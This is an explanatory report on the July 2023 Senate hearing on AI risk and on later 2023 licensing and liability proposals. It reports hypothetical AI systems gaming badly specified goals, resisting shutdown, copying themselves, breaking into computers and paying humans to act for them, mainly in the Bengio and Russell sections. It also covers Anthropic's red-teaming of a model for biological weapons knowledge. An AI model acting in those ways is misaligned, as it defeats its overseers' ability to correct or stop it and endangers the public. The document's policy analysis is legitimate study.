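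In May Blumenthal had taken Altman's sentence about the end of humanity to be about jobs, but in July he raised the danger of extinction himself. He said that people in Connecticut kept telling him AI was "scary", and that the image of a machine out of control held their attention. The witnesses' written statements had reinforced those fears, he said, including the fear of "potentially even human extinction". He had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency, which he wanted to write rules and fund research into countermeasures. These would guard against, for example, a system that resists every attempt to turn it off, or one that starts a nuclear response to an attack that never happened. He still described unemployment, along with extinction, as potentially one of the worst nightmares.

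### Amodei on biological weapons

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, grouped the risks of AI by when they might arise. Bias, false information and the loss of privacy were already present. In two to three years, people might be able to misuse AI's scientific skill for large-scale destruction. Later still, systems that act on their own might escape human control and, at the extreme, threaten humanity. He called this last group "at least potentially real" but too abstract and distant for lawmakers to approach directly. Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, had signed the statement about extinction, but he suggested that senators deal with nearer risks first, as practice.

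Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in a textbook, which he said was one of the things that kept people safe. Anthropic had studied whether AI could supply this knowledge, and found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the models he expected in two to three years, Amodei saw a substantial risk that they would fill in all the missing pieces and enable many more people to carry out a large-scale attack. His written statement made this warning conditional on developers not having put suitable safeguards in place, but he left out the condition when he spoke.

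The finding about existing models came from tests, while the date was a forecast. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the day after the hearing, describes the tests. Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of a model, using an interface without the monitoring that protects the public version. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though infrequently in most areas, and there were signs that larger models were more capable. Anthropic judged that the help to an attacker was "likely small today" but growing fairly fast, and it worried that the danger was two to three years away instead of five or more.

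The company withheld the details because they were sensitive, so outsiders could not check the result. It also said it still had to compare the help an attacker gets from a model with the help available from a search engine. Without that comparison, the study could show what information a model was able to provide, but not how much closer that information would bring anyone to a working weapon. Amodei offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted more detail.

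His forecast also relied on three growth rates. By his account, companies were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and better methods doubled the value of each calculation every year. Multiplied together, those rates give growth of roughly six to twenty times a year. The rates were rough estimates of real trends, and the prediction that this growth would lead to a usable weapon required a further judgment.

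Anthropic later ran the kind of comparison that was missing in 2023. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk*, from March 2025, reports that novices who had the company's newest model did somewhat better at a weapons-planning task than people without one, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The report came out four months before the earliest date in Amodei's forecast.

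Amodei expected the worst biological dangers in two to three years, and others repeated his estimate in more alarming terms. Blumenthal said that "a number of" the witnesses expected them in two years, although only Amodei had given such a date. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported his estimate as "as little as two years". The headline of The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) attributed the concern to both parties, but neither of the Republicans who spoke, Hawley and Blackburn, mentioned biological weapons.

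### Bengio on losing control

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, explained to senators how an AI system could escape human control, which Altman had not done. He compared giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract. No contract can cover every circumstance, so the other party can follow its wording while defeating its purpose. A machine can do the same with a badly specified goal, and programmers usually find the loophole only after the machine has used it. Such a machine might also resist being turned off, because it couldn't achieve its goal if it were. If it were more capable than people, it might copy itself to other computers, earn or steal money and pay humans to do things for it. Bengio thought people might have only a few chances to get the goals right.

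Bengio had recently revised his opinion of how soon human-level AI could exist, because systems like ChatGPT had surprised him. He used to expect it in a few decades to a century, and now thought a few years to a couple of decades was plausible. He wrote that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, gave the same range. LeCun did not sign the extinction statement, so a researcher could evidently accept the shorter range without sharing the fear of extinction. Bengio was most troubled by the possibility of human-level AI in about five years, since scientists and governments would probably need longer than that to prepare.

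He told Blumenthal that regulation and liability could reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100", a figure that does not appear in his written statement. He called this his calculation, but he did not show his working or give a starting probability. A hundredfold cut would reduce a risk of one in ten to one in a thousand, which is still high if everyone could die, whereas a starting risk of one in a million would have been little reason to hold the hearing. The figure is best read as a way of saying that good rules would help very much.

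Bengio also concluded from it that some risk would remain, because bad actors would ignore the rules. He therefore wanted laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI. He said they should be non-profit, to keep the defence of humanity separate from making money, and spread across several allied countries in case one government stopped being democratic. His other recommendations included licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, an international treaty, and bans on powerful systems that nobody had convincingly shown to be safe.

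### Russell on proof and recall

Russell had spent most of a decade working on how people can keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves. *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023) includes human extinction in its opening summary. Russell told the senators that Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. He compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to an email from aliens announcing their arrival.

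Russell thought language models worsened the old problem of badly chosen goals. Engineers had chosen the goals of earlier systems, though sometimes badly. A language model learns to imitate what people write, and people write in order to persuade, sell or win office. Russell argued that the model may pick up such goals, and that nobody can look inside it to find out which. He did not claim to have shown that this happens.

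Russell proposed that providers should have to prove their AI systems are safe. Governments already require this of aircraft and medicines. He said they require it of sandwiches too, and that sandwiches were subject to far more regulations than AI. A company that couldn't show its product met the safety criteria would not be allowed to sell it. "If that's not possible, so be it," he said. But he conceded that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would catch exactly the systems that might end humanity. He proposed starting with behaviour that a regulator can recognise, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, helping terrorists build biological weapons or defaming real people. The government would take any system that did these things off the market until the company showed that it would never do them again.

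Since that might ruin the company, Russell expected the threat to make developers learn how their systems work. He said no government agency could match the money going into AI, so the law had to direct some of that money towards safety. At the hearing he estimated the investment in companies working on AGI at roughly $10 billion a month. His written source, the investor Ian Hogarth, had counted $20 billion in the first three months of 2023, or about $7 billion a month. Russell also put the value of AGI itself at $14 quadrillion or more, on the assumption that it would raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living and so multiply the world's output about tenfold. Bengio (2023) found this estimate plausible in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, a paper for a federal advisory committee about a week later.

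Like a lawsuit, a forced recall comes only after the harmful behaviour has begun. To address this weakness, Russell proposed a second duty to build in an off switch and use it as soon as a system starts to copy itself. Amodei preferred to stop dangerous systems earlier, through compulsory tests during training and before release. He also accepted recalls, because he expected that at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, a system would pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe.

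### Elections first

The senators had nine turns of questions between them, and the table below gives the subjects in order.

| Turn | Senator | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blumenthal | Threats to the 2024 election |
| 2 | Hawley | Google's stake in Anthropic, the targeting of voters, Google Search |
| 3 | Klobuchar | Political deepfakes, voice scams, control over one's name and likeness, data for researchers |
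| 4 | Blackburn | Privacy, self-regulation, artists' income |
| 5 | Blumenthal | Private lawsuits, superhuman AI, countermeasures |
| 6 | Hawley | Chips, Taiwan, workers in Kenya |
| 7 | Blumenthal | A pause, foreign rivals, safety brakes, incident reports |
| 8 | Hawley | What Congress should do first, payment for personal data |
| 9 | Blumenthal | Qualifications of testers, open-source models |

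Only Blumenthal asked directly about machines escaping control or about biological attack, and he waited until his second turn. He asked about elections first and explained why: "Nothing better than an election to focus the attention of Congress." Russell warned that a system could read everything a person had published, write false messages tailored to that person, and do this for a million people "before lunch". Bengio wanted governments to stop companies from releasing large models for anyone to adapt. Blumenthal took the answers as an argument for the agency he already wanted, a single body with power over the whole field.

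Klobuchar was unimpressed by small labels on fake videos. When Russell compared them to the disclosures that Congress requires on credit card offers, she said a credit card was hardly like somebody falsely announcing a nuclear explosion. He suggested a big red frame around any machine-generated image. She also asked about criminals who imitate a grandchild's voice to get money from a grandmother. Bengio answered that the law punishes counterfeiting money severely and should punish "counterfeiting humans" at least as severely. Russell also told her that he had negotiated for three years for research access to a social media company's data, but the company backed out at the end.

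Blackburn asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and Russell said no. She then turned to musicians, as she had in May. She said the country singer Martina McBride had tried to build a playlist on Spotify and had to refresh its suggestions 13 times before a song by a woman appeared. Blackburn also described AI as a way to rob artists of their living. The witnesses listed several of these harms among the present risks, but Klobuchar, Blackburn and Hawley, three of the four senators who spoke, did not ask about the danger of catastrophe that Bengio and Russell had come to warn about.

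### Joining the agency to the lawsuit

In May, Hawley had presented lawsuits as an alternative to an agency, arguing that industries tend to capture their regulators. Blumenthal opened his second turn by agreeing that agencies often become captive, and said "this one is too important to allow it to become captive". He still wanted an agency, but with a private right of action alongside it as "one very good check".

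With both in place, people injured by a company can still sue it even if it has won over its regulator. This works only if the law does not let companies use the agency's approval as a defence, which Blumenthal did not discuss. He acknowledged that the witnesses were not lawyers, said he hoped they would support the idea and noted for the record that they were nodding.

Russell had just given Blackburn an example of a law that lacks enforcement. Companies may not make automated calls to people on the federal Do Not Call list, yet he guessed that they do so hundreds of billions of times a year, or even a trillion. Hawley had made a similar point in his opening remarks, when he said that rights on paper mean nothing to people who can't get into court. He and Blumenthal had already introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act to secure that access.

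Blumenthal then asked about superhuman AI. He said the witnesses had mostly described people using AI to make a virus, but the phrase made him think of a machine that might "on its own" create a pandemic, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president or poison Washington's water supply. This was much closer to what Bengio and Russell feared than anything a senator had said in May. He was less accurate about the timing, believing all three witnesses agreed that such machines were "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei replied that truly autonomous systems were further off than the biological risks, though perhaps not by much. Bengio said it might be a few years or a couple of decades. Russell had written that AGI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, and that their timing was hard to predict.

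Blumenthal asked whether countermeasures were possible and whether his proposed agency should develop them. Amodei said the critical thing was measuring the danger, since otherwise any approval would be "a rubber stamp". He suggested giving the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body that specialises in measurement. He later said he did not mind whether Congress created a new agency or extended the powers of existing ones, so long as it acted fast. Russell and Bengio wanted a new agency. Bengio argued that Congress could not write every necessary protection into a statute in advance, and that the country needed a single voice when dealing with other governments. None of the witnesses objected to an agency, unlike IBM's Montgomery in May.

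### Hawley's nightmare

Hawley listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. He said the "true nightmare" would be a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and were "basically governments unto themselves", alongside the governments of the United States and other countries.

Hawley spent his first turn asking Amodei about Anthropic's investors. Google had reportedly put $300 million into the company for at least a 10 percent stake, which Amodei said sounded broadly correct. He added that Google had no seats on the board and that the relationship was mainly about the computing hardware Anthropic needed. Hawley asked whether Google planned to build Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, into its search engine. Amodei said that was not happening at the time, but he couldn't speak for the future. Hawley imagined a model with information about each voter's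 weaknesses, combined with a search engine that made money by holding people's attention.

Amodei described Anthropic's training method, constitutional AI, in which the developer writes principles and trains the model to judge its own answers against them. One principle was that it should not produce misinformation. Hawley asked, "Do you tell it not to help massive companies make a profit?" He thought that what counts as ethical would depend on who controlled the technology, and that Google or Microsoft would see nothing wrong with capturing consumers' attention by any means.

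Hawley wanted to know who would control AI, which is separate from Russell's question of whether people could keep control of it at all. Solving Russell's problem would not settle Hawley's question, because a machine that reliably obeys its owner makes the owner more powerful. The question also matters for licensing. Bengio warned in his written statement that licences might concentrate power in a few corporations, and he proposed that a substantial share of licence holders be required to spread the benefits to the public. Hawley put his questions on corporate control to Amodei rather than Bengio.

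In his second turn, Hawley brought up a Wall Street Journal article from the day before about Kenyan workers who had helped to screen descriptions of violence and sexual abuse out of ChatGPT and said the work had traumatised them. Their average pay was between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, though OpenAI said it had believed they were getting more than $12. Hawley called this "very old-fashioned, disgusting, immoral labor exploitation". Amodei replied that constitutional AI reduced the need for such work, and that he believed more than three quarters of the workers at Anthropic's contractors were in the United States and Canada. Hawley linked the story to decades of lost American jobs and also used the word "dystopia" for it.

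### Taiwan and the time to regulate

Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the finished models on companies' servers. He argued that if the United States kept chips and models from its adversaries, it would have "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without losing its lead. His written statement added that because AI was so hard to control, strict standards might slow its development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

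Amodei shared the fear of falling behind China and gave it as one of his reasons for building AI. That fear is usually used to argue against regulation, since a country that slows its own companies lets a rival pass, but he concluded that the United States should hold its rivals back so that it could be strict at home without falling behind. His argument depends on the controls working and on the government using the extra time to impose the standards. A government could easily restrict foreigners and put off restricting its own industry.

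Hawley asked where most AI chips were made, and Amodei named TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. When Hawley suggested limiting or banning parts made in China, Amodei said he did not know much about that and was more worried about American products getting into the wrong hands. Hawley then asked how a successful Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect AI production. Amodei said a very large fraction of the chips passed through Taiwan at some stage. Russell thought that if the invasion came the next day, "we would be in a huge amount of trouble", although he understood that there were plans to sabotage TSMC's factories so that China could not use them.

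Hawley said this was sad because sabotage would be the best case. He called for the United States to separate its supply chain from China's very quickly, wherever it could. Amodei agreed that chip production had to move to America faster, but he estimated that new factories would take five to seven years, while some of the frightening uses of AI were two to three years away. By these estimates, the factories would come too late for those uses, and any breathing room would have to come from controls on chips and models that already existed. Hawley did not mention the strict standards that this breathing room was meant to allow.

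Blumenthal later asked who America's closest competitors were. Russell put Britain first, for basic research. He had been in China a month earlier and thought that "we've slightly overstated the level of threat that they currently present". He said Chinese developers had mostly built copies of American systems that were not nearly as good. At an event for the country's top 50 AI start-ups, about 40 seemed to have state security as their main customer, so the industry was strongest at recognising faces and voices. He also said officials were ruining a good academic sector by setting publication targets. But he said China had publicly declared its aim to lead the world and was probably investing more public money than the United States.

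Russell's assessment was a first-hand impression of China at one moment, and he qualified it with the word "currently". Blumenthal joked in reply that it was hard to build a superhuman thinking machine "if you don't allow humans to think". Neither man asked what the assessment implied for regulation. If China was further behind than senators thought, America had more time for strict rules, even without new controls on chips.

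Bengio said every country should follow some basic safety rules, because a rogue developer could otherwise move to one without them, and that the first agreement should be with China. He wanted allies to develop countermeasures together and keep some of the research secret, perhaps starting with the G7 group of rich democracies or the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Blumenthal liked the idea of an American agency that would cooperate with foreign ones. He had noted in his opening remarks that China apparently agreed to keep AI out of decisions on nuclear war.

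### The pause again

Blumenthal dismissed the idea of a pause, saying, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to the Gold Rush, with everybody trying to reach the gold and very few law enforcers around. In May he had argued that America's adversaries would not wait, but now he pointed to the companies' rush for profit. This is a weaker argument against a pause imposed by law, because he was proposing to supply the missing law enforcers.

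Bengio and Russell had both signed the pause letter, but neither defended it. Amodei's statement included a proposal that could also slow development, since a company would have to wait until its model passed the tests, however long that took. Altman had suggested much the same in May. Blumenthal supported compulsory testing but did not discuss how long it might delay a company.

### Models that nobody can recall

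Blumenthal asked whether the law should require "safety brakes", Microsoft's term for a way to shut a system down, and Amodei said it should. All three witnesses also favoured requiring companies to report accidents, as airlines do, and Amodei did not think this would hold back innovation. Blumenthal had learned as an attorney general that many consumers ignore recalls, so he wanted an enforcer, "a cop on the AI beat".

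A recall is much harder once the developer has given its model away. Blumenthal and Hawley had written to Meta about its language model LLaMA. The first version had leaked, and Meta released the second to the public. Amodei said that a company running a model on its own computers can monitor its use, change the model and cut off anyone who abuses it. He said of an uncontrolled release, "It's entirely out of your hands." He thought the open models released so far carried fairly limited risks, but he worried about larger models to come. Bengio, who had championed open-source software throughout his career, quoted Hinton as asking whether anybody would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software.

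If a released model cannot be recalled, the law has to act before release or hold someone liable afterwards. Bengio wanted the government to define dangerous systems and have them carefully evaluated before release. On liability, Russell said that a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets would bear some responsibility for a bomb, whatever warning it had printed on the packet. For bad actors, who would ignore both rules, he had a more radical plan under which computers would run only programs that come with proof that they are safe. Governments might be able to build this check into the hardware because very few factories can make advanced chips, though he admitted in writing that the change would be "a huge lift".

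### What the two leaders took away

In his last turn, Hawley asked each witness for the one or two things Congress should do immediately. Russell wanted an agency and the removal of systems that behave unacceptably. Bengio wanted as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. Amodei asked for tests and gave his most urgent warning of the day, that "we're going to have a really bad time" if nothing restrained AI systems by 2025 or 2026, or possibly even 2024. Hawley called their answers really helpful, then asked whether AI companies should have to pay people for using their personal data.

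The summaries that the two senators' offices published afterwards also emphasize different subjects. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, begins with elections, but its second heading is about autonomous and rogue AI, and it repeats Bengio's hundredfold estimate. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, covers the power of large technology companies, supply chains and jobs sent abroad. It doesn't mention biological weapons or extinction.

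The hearing encouraged people who already worried about extinction. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was meant to be a handful of quotations but grew long because the hearing dealt with the subject "a surprising amount". Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised witnesses and committee members for a substantive discussion. Among the senators, Blumenthal deserves most of that praise. He kept the record open for two weeks for colleagues' written questions, but the printed volume lists none, only the witnesses' statements and Hawley's newspaper article.

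## Licensing and liability in the proposals of June to September 2023

Between May and September 2023, senators made five main proposals to license AI companies, expose them to lawsuits, or both. Three were bills. The other two were outlines, one by Josh Hawley and one by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

### Hawley adds a licence

In May Hawley had said that he did not trust a new agency and would rather let people sue. On 7 June he published five principles for AI legislation. *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (Senator Hawley's office, 2023) listed a private right of action first, but the fifth principle would require a licence for anyone working on generative AI models, which produce text, images or sound in response to a prompt.

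The other principles would stop companies from collecting sensitive personal data without consent and from offering generative AI to children. They would also ban imports of AI chips and technology from China and bar American companies from helping China develop AI.

Hawley did not say who would issue the licences, although the issuer was what he had objected to in May. Licensing requires a regulator, new or existing, so he had accepted one in some form. He also set no minimum size or capability, whereas Altman wanted licences only for future, more powerful models. Read literally, Hawley's rule would have covered both ChatGPT and a graduate student adapting a small model at home. He said it was meant to protect consumers and promote transparency.

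### Removing a defence

A week later Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The U.S. Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023) makes two short additions to the 1996 law. An online service could no longer use Section 230 to defeat a civil claim or criminal charge if the conduct at issue involved its use or provision of generative AI. The service would still have Section 230's protection for removing objectionable material in good faith.

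Senator Hawley's office said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers and Deny AI Companies* that the bill would empower people harmed by generative AI to sue in federal or state court. The bill would remove a defence but create no new right to sue, so a plaintiff would still have to prove a claim under some other law, such as negligence. Altman had told the subcommittee that OpenAI was not claiming that defence, so for OpenAI the bill would mostly have settled a legal question that Marcus considered open.

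The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the bill would have a much larger effect. In *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, it warned that the bill could stop the next digital revolution before it started. In a separate critique, it argued that the bill's definition of generative AI was broad enough to cover autocomplete and perhaps spellchecking. It added that Section 230 is valuable largely because it lets a company get a bad claim dismissed before legal costs mount.

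The complaint about the definition is fair because the bill covers any system that can generate new text from a prompt or other data. A small website might lose the chance to have a lawsuit dismissed quickly because the plaintiff blamed its autocomplete box. The prediction about innovation is harder to accept, since plaintiffs would still have had to win their cases and it was uncertain whether chatbots were protected from such lawsuits in the first place.

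### Two bills for a commission

Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, first proposed a commission for digital platforms in 2022. He reintroduced the bill with Peter Welch two days after Altman's hearing, which had given the idea momentum, according to Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023). The new version dealt with AI more explicitly.

The U.S. Senate's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) would have the president appoint five commissioners, at most three of them from one party. The commission's budget would rise from $100 million in the first year to $500 million from 2027. The sponsors listed harms including the collapse of local newspapers, addiction, disinformation and discrimination, and warned that generative AI could magnify them, but they did not list mass death or loss of control.

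The bill contains no licensing requirement. A chatbot would probably count as a platform, because the definition includes online services that offer users content "primarily generated by algorithmic processes". But the commission's specific powers to require audits and public risk assessments apply only to "systemically important" platforms, which must have significant engagement among their users, for example in groups or through posts. ChatGPT's users talk to the program and not to each other, so these rules might not have applied to OpenAI.

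The commission could still have regulated OpenAI through its general rulemaking power or through an 18-member Code Council. The council would have six representatives of platforms, six members from public interest groups and universities, and six technical experts. It would have between 180 and 360 days to vote on a code, and the public would then have at least 45 days to comment. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT.

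The bill is stronger on enforcement. Anyone who claimed a platform had harmed them could complain to the commission or sue in federal court, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. A company that knowingly broke the law could face penalties of up to 15 percent of its previous year's global revenue. The commission could also order a company to stop if it believed the company was about to break a rule. This would let the commission act before anyone was hurt, but only if it had already written the rule.

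Lindsey Graham had asked in May for an agency that could issue and revoke licences. On 27 July he and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*. Much of the 158-page bill came from earlier proposals on competition and privacy, but Tech Policy Press' *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things* identified its Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms as new. According to the Milken Institute, a think tank, a platform's dominance would be judged by a combination of its net annual sales and its monthly users in the United States. A summary from Graham's office named Facebook, Google and Amazon as examples of the companies to police, and said dominant platforms could lose their licences if they repeatedly broke the law.

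The bill also restricted foreign control of dominant platforms. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023 including ownership rule*, a platform's operator would need American owners or an American subsidiary. Foreigners could make up only a minority of the subsidiary's board, and no citizen of a foreign adversary could be a director.

Graham had compared AI to nuclear power, but his bill would license companies based on their size, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors based on what they can do, however small the owner. Under the bill, Amazon would need a licence even if it built no AI, while a small laboratory with a dangerous model would not need one.

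### The framework of 8 September

Blumenthal and Hawley brought licences and lawsuits together in a framework for an AI act, which Senator Blumenthal's office published under five headings.

Under the first heading, licensing, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting accidents. The body could audit applicants and would work with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general. It would also track how AI affected employment. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff were meant to limit regulatory capture.

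The senators went further than Altman, who had wanted to exempt the models of 2023, by naming GPT-4. Their licence was otherwise vaguer than his. A developer would have to test its model, but the framework does not specify a test that the model must pass or a power to withdraw a licence. A company could conceivably report alarming test results as required and keep its licence. The two senators addressed part of this gap in their later AI Risk Evaluation Act, which, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, would forbid developers to deploy new advanced models before complying with Energy Department requirements.

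Under the second heading, both the oversight body and private individuals could hold companies liable when their models breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that courts recognise. Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to AI. It would also prohibit some harms that had already appeared, including nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

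Under the third heading, national security, Congress would use export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models, hardware and related equipment to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that grossly violated human rights. This went beyond the chip restrictions that the Biden administration had imposed on China in October 2022, because it also covered models.

The fourth heading was transparency. Developers would have to disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limits and safety, and give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate it. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine, and companies would have to mark deepfakes. The oversight body would keep a public database of models and serious accidents.

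Under its last heading, which covered consumers and children, the framework would require "safety brakes" in high-risk uses of AI. The senators' examples were duties to tell people when AI had made a decision about them and to let them ask for a human review. These duties would help someone refused a loan by a bank's software, but they would not shut down a system that was resisting human control. The framework does not mention extinction, biological weapons or loss of control, though Blumenthal had raised all three in July.

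People worried about AI catastrophe welcomed Hawley and Blumenthal's framework anyway. Daniel Colson, who ran an AI policy institute, called it a major step in the right direction, according to The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework*. He counted licensing, liability and limits on international transfer among safety advocates' most important aims. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* argued that a bill would need specific criteria for which systems required a licence, and that the oversight body should adjust those criteria over time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also thought Congress had to define key terms before anybody could license AI developers.

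### One accident under five proposals

Suppose a start-up sells access to a general model, somewhat stronger than GPT-4, through its website. A customer with little scientific training uses the model to spread a disease that kills 300 people. The table shows what each proposal would have required of the start-up before release and what it would have allowed after the deaths.

| Proposal | Form | Before release | After the deaths |
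|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's principles | Outline | A licence, on unstated conditions | Families can sue over harm from the model |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Bill | Nothing | Families can use existing law, and the company cannot invoke Section 230 |
| Bennet and Welch | Bill | No licence, but compliance with any rules the commission has made | Families and states can sue if the company broke the act or a rule, and the commission can impose penalties |
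| Graham and Warren | Bill | A licence only if the company is a dominant platform | Federal agencies can enforce the act, and a dominant platform can lose its licence for repeated violations |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework | Outline | Registration, risk management and testing, with possible audits | The oversight body and the families can take the company to court, and the accident goes into a public database |

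Only the two outlines would definitely have required the start-up to get a licence. Of the three bills, Bennet and Welch's came closest to requiring tests, but it might have exempted the company as a small business. The senators who wanted to stop a dangerous release in advance had not yet written a bill that would do so.

The families would also find it hard to win. Under the Section 230 bill, they would have to convince a court that the start-up had been careless or its product defective, and that the company was liable for someone else's crime. Hawley's first principle covered harm "inflicted by AI models", but it is unclear whether that included harm a user inflicted with a model's help. The framework had no separate rule for a start-up that publishes its model for anyone to download, although Amodei had warned in July about losing control of such models.

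### The hearing of 12 September

Four days after publishing the framework, Blumenthal and Hawley held a hearing on it. Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. The witnesses were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, which designs the chips that most large models run on; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

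Some officials saw no need for a new regulator. Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that existing agencies had the skill and experience to regulate AI, according to Mintz's *Leader Schumer Holds Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023). Blumenthal answered this view in his opening remarks, saying that the country already had safety laws for aircraft and medicines, but nobody concluded from them that cars and medical devices needed no rules of their own.

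Smith endorsed the framework almost entirely. He called licences indispensable for the most advanced models and the riskiest uses, and compared them to a driving licence. But he did not think a single agency could handle everything, because the Food and Drug Administration would still have to approve medicines and so would need to learn to assess AI, as would every other agency that enforced the law. He also wanted any AI that controlled a power grid or water supply to have what Microsoft called safety brakes, which he compared to the circuit breaker in a house.

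Hartzog called most AI policy up to then "half measures", including transparency, efforts to reduce bias, and ethical principles. He also included audits and certifications, which he said companies reduce to box-ticking. His criticism applied to much of the framework, since its licence depended on companies maintaining the right programmes. He recommended that Congress regulate how companies design AI systems, impose duties of loyalty and care, and forbid some uses, such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. He also said lawmakers should ask whether a system ought to exist before putting guardrails on it.

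Blumenthal took Hartzog's warning against half measures as encouragement to be bold. Mazie Hirono said AI was everywhere and asked how anyone would recognise a full measure. Hartzog later defined a half measure as one that is necessary but insufficient, gives the illusion of having done enough, and leaves the companies' financial incentives unchanged.

John Kennedy, who had asked in May what rules might stop AI from killing everyone, thought the Senate could take only "baby steps". He said most senators knew only that AI might make life much better "if it doesn't make our lives worse first", and were not nearly ready to write a well-designed bill. His own first step was a labeling bill with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, which would entitle people to know when a "robot" had generated what they were seeing, and who owned it.

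Much of the hearing again dealt with more familiar harms. Amy Klobuchar asked about elections, scams and local newspapers, and Hirono about Russian and Chinese disinformation after the Maui wildfire. Marsha Blackburn said that "we don't always want to look at the doomsday scenarios" and turned to China's surveillance of the Uyghurs and Iran's surveillance of women. Hawley asked Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's chatbot from 13 to 18. Smith did not agree, because he wanted eighth graders to be able to get help with algebra. He said that he was not asking for trust and that this was the reason for a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

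### "Science fiction"

In his opening statement, Dally dismissed the danger that Bengio and Russell had described in July, calling uncontrollable AGI "science fiction, not reality". He said that AI was a computer program that took an input and produced an output, and that people would always decide how much power to give it.

Blumenthal replied that "science fiction has a way of coming true" and that many people shared the fear. He added that "whether it's fact-based or not", the fear was in people's minds and affected their trust, and he asked how to counter the perception as well as how to prevent the reality. His September remarks left open whether the fear had any factual basis, although in July he had described machines that resist being turned off as a danger the government should prepare for.

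Dally proposed keeping a human between a model's output and anything that could do grave harm. This is sensible for a power grid, one of his examples. It works less well if the people in between act on the system's behalf, and Bengio had told the same subcommittee that a capable system might pay humans to do so. It also depends on every operator choosing to take the precaution, and Dally himself stressed that anyone could obtain the algorithms and that many models were freely available. No senator raised these points with him.

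### What Ossoff wanted defined

In May, Jon Ossoff asked Altman which models a licence would cover. He returned to the question in September and pursued it further than anyone else, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript shows that much was still undecided. He asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models at any given time or all models above a fixed level of capability.

Smith said people in industry, government and universities were still working on this. A model like GPT-4, which could do perhaps 10,000 things well, was fairly easy to regulate, he said, because it was expensive to build and few would exist. He asked the senators to imagine an academic who builds a cheap open-source model that does only four things well, one of which is helping to create a virus that could spread around the world. A limit based on computing power or general ability would miss that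 model, but a rule broad enough to catch it might require licences from many people whose models were harmless.

Ossoff then asked whether the licence would cover training a model, selling access to it, or using it in a product. Smith answered that it should mostly be a licence to deploy. He said a regulator might certify that a future "GPT-12" is safe, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for a new aircraft before Boeing can sell it to an airline. Developers might also have to tell the regulator when they started and finished training a model.

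Dally preferred to judge a model by its application, because a model that chooses a medical procedure can kill a patient, while one that controls a building's temperature can at worst leave people uncomfortable. IBM's Montgomery had recommended a similar approach, "precision regulation", in May. Both proposals had the weakness that a general model has no single application.

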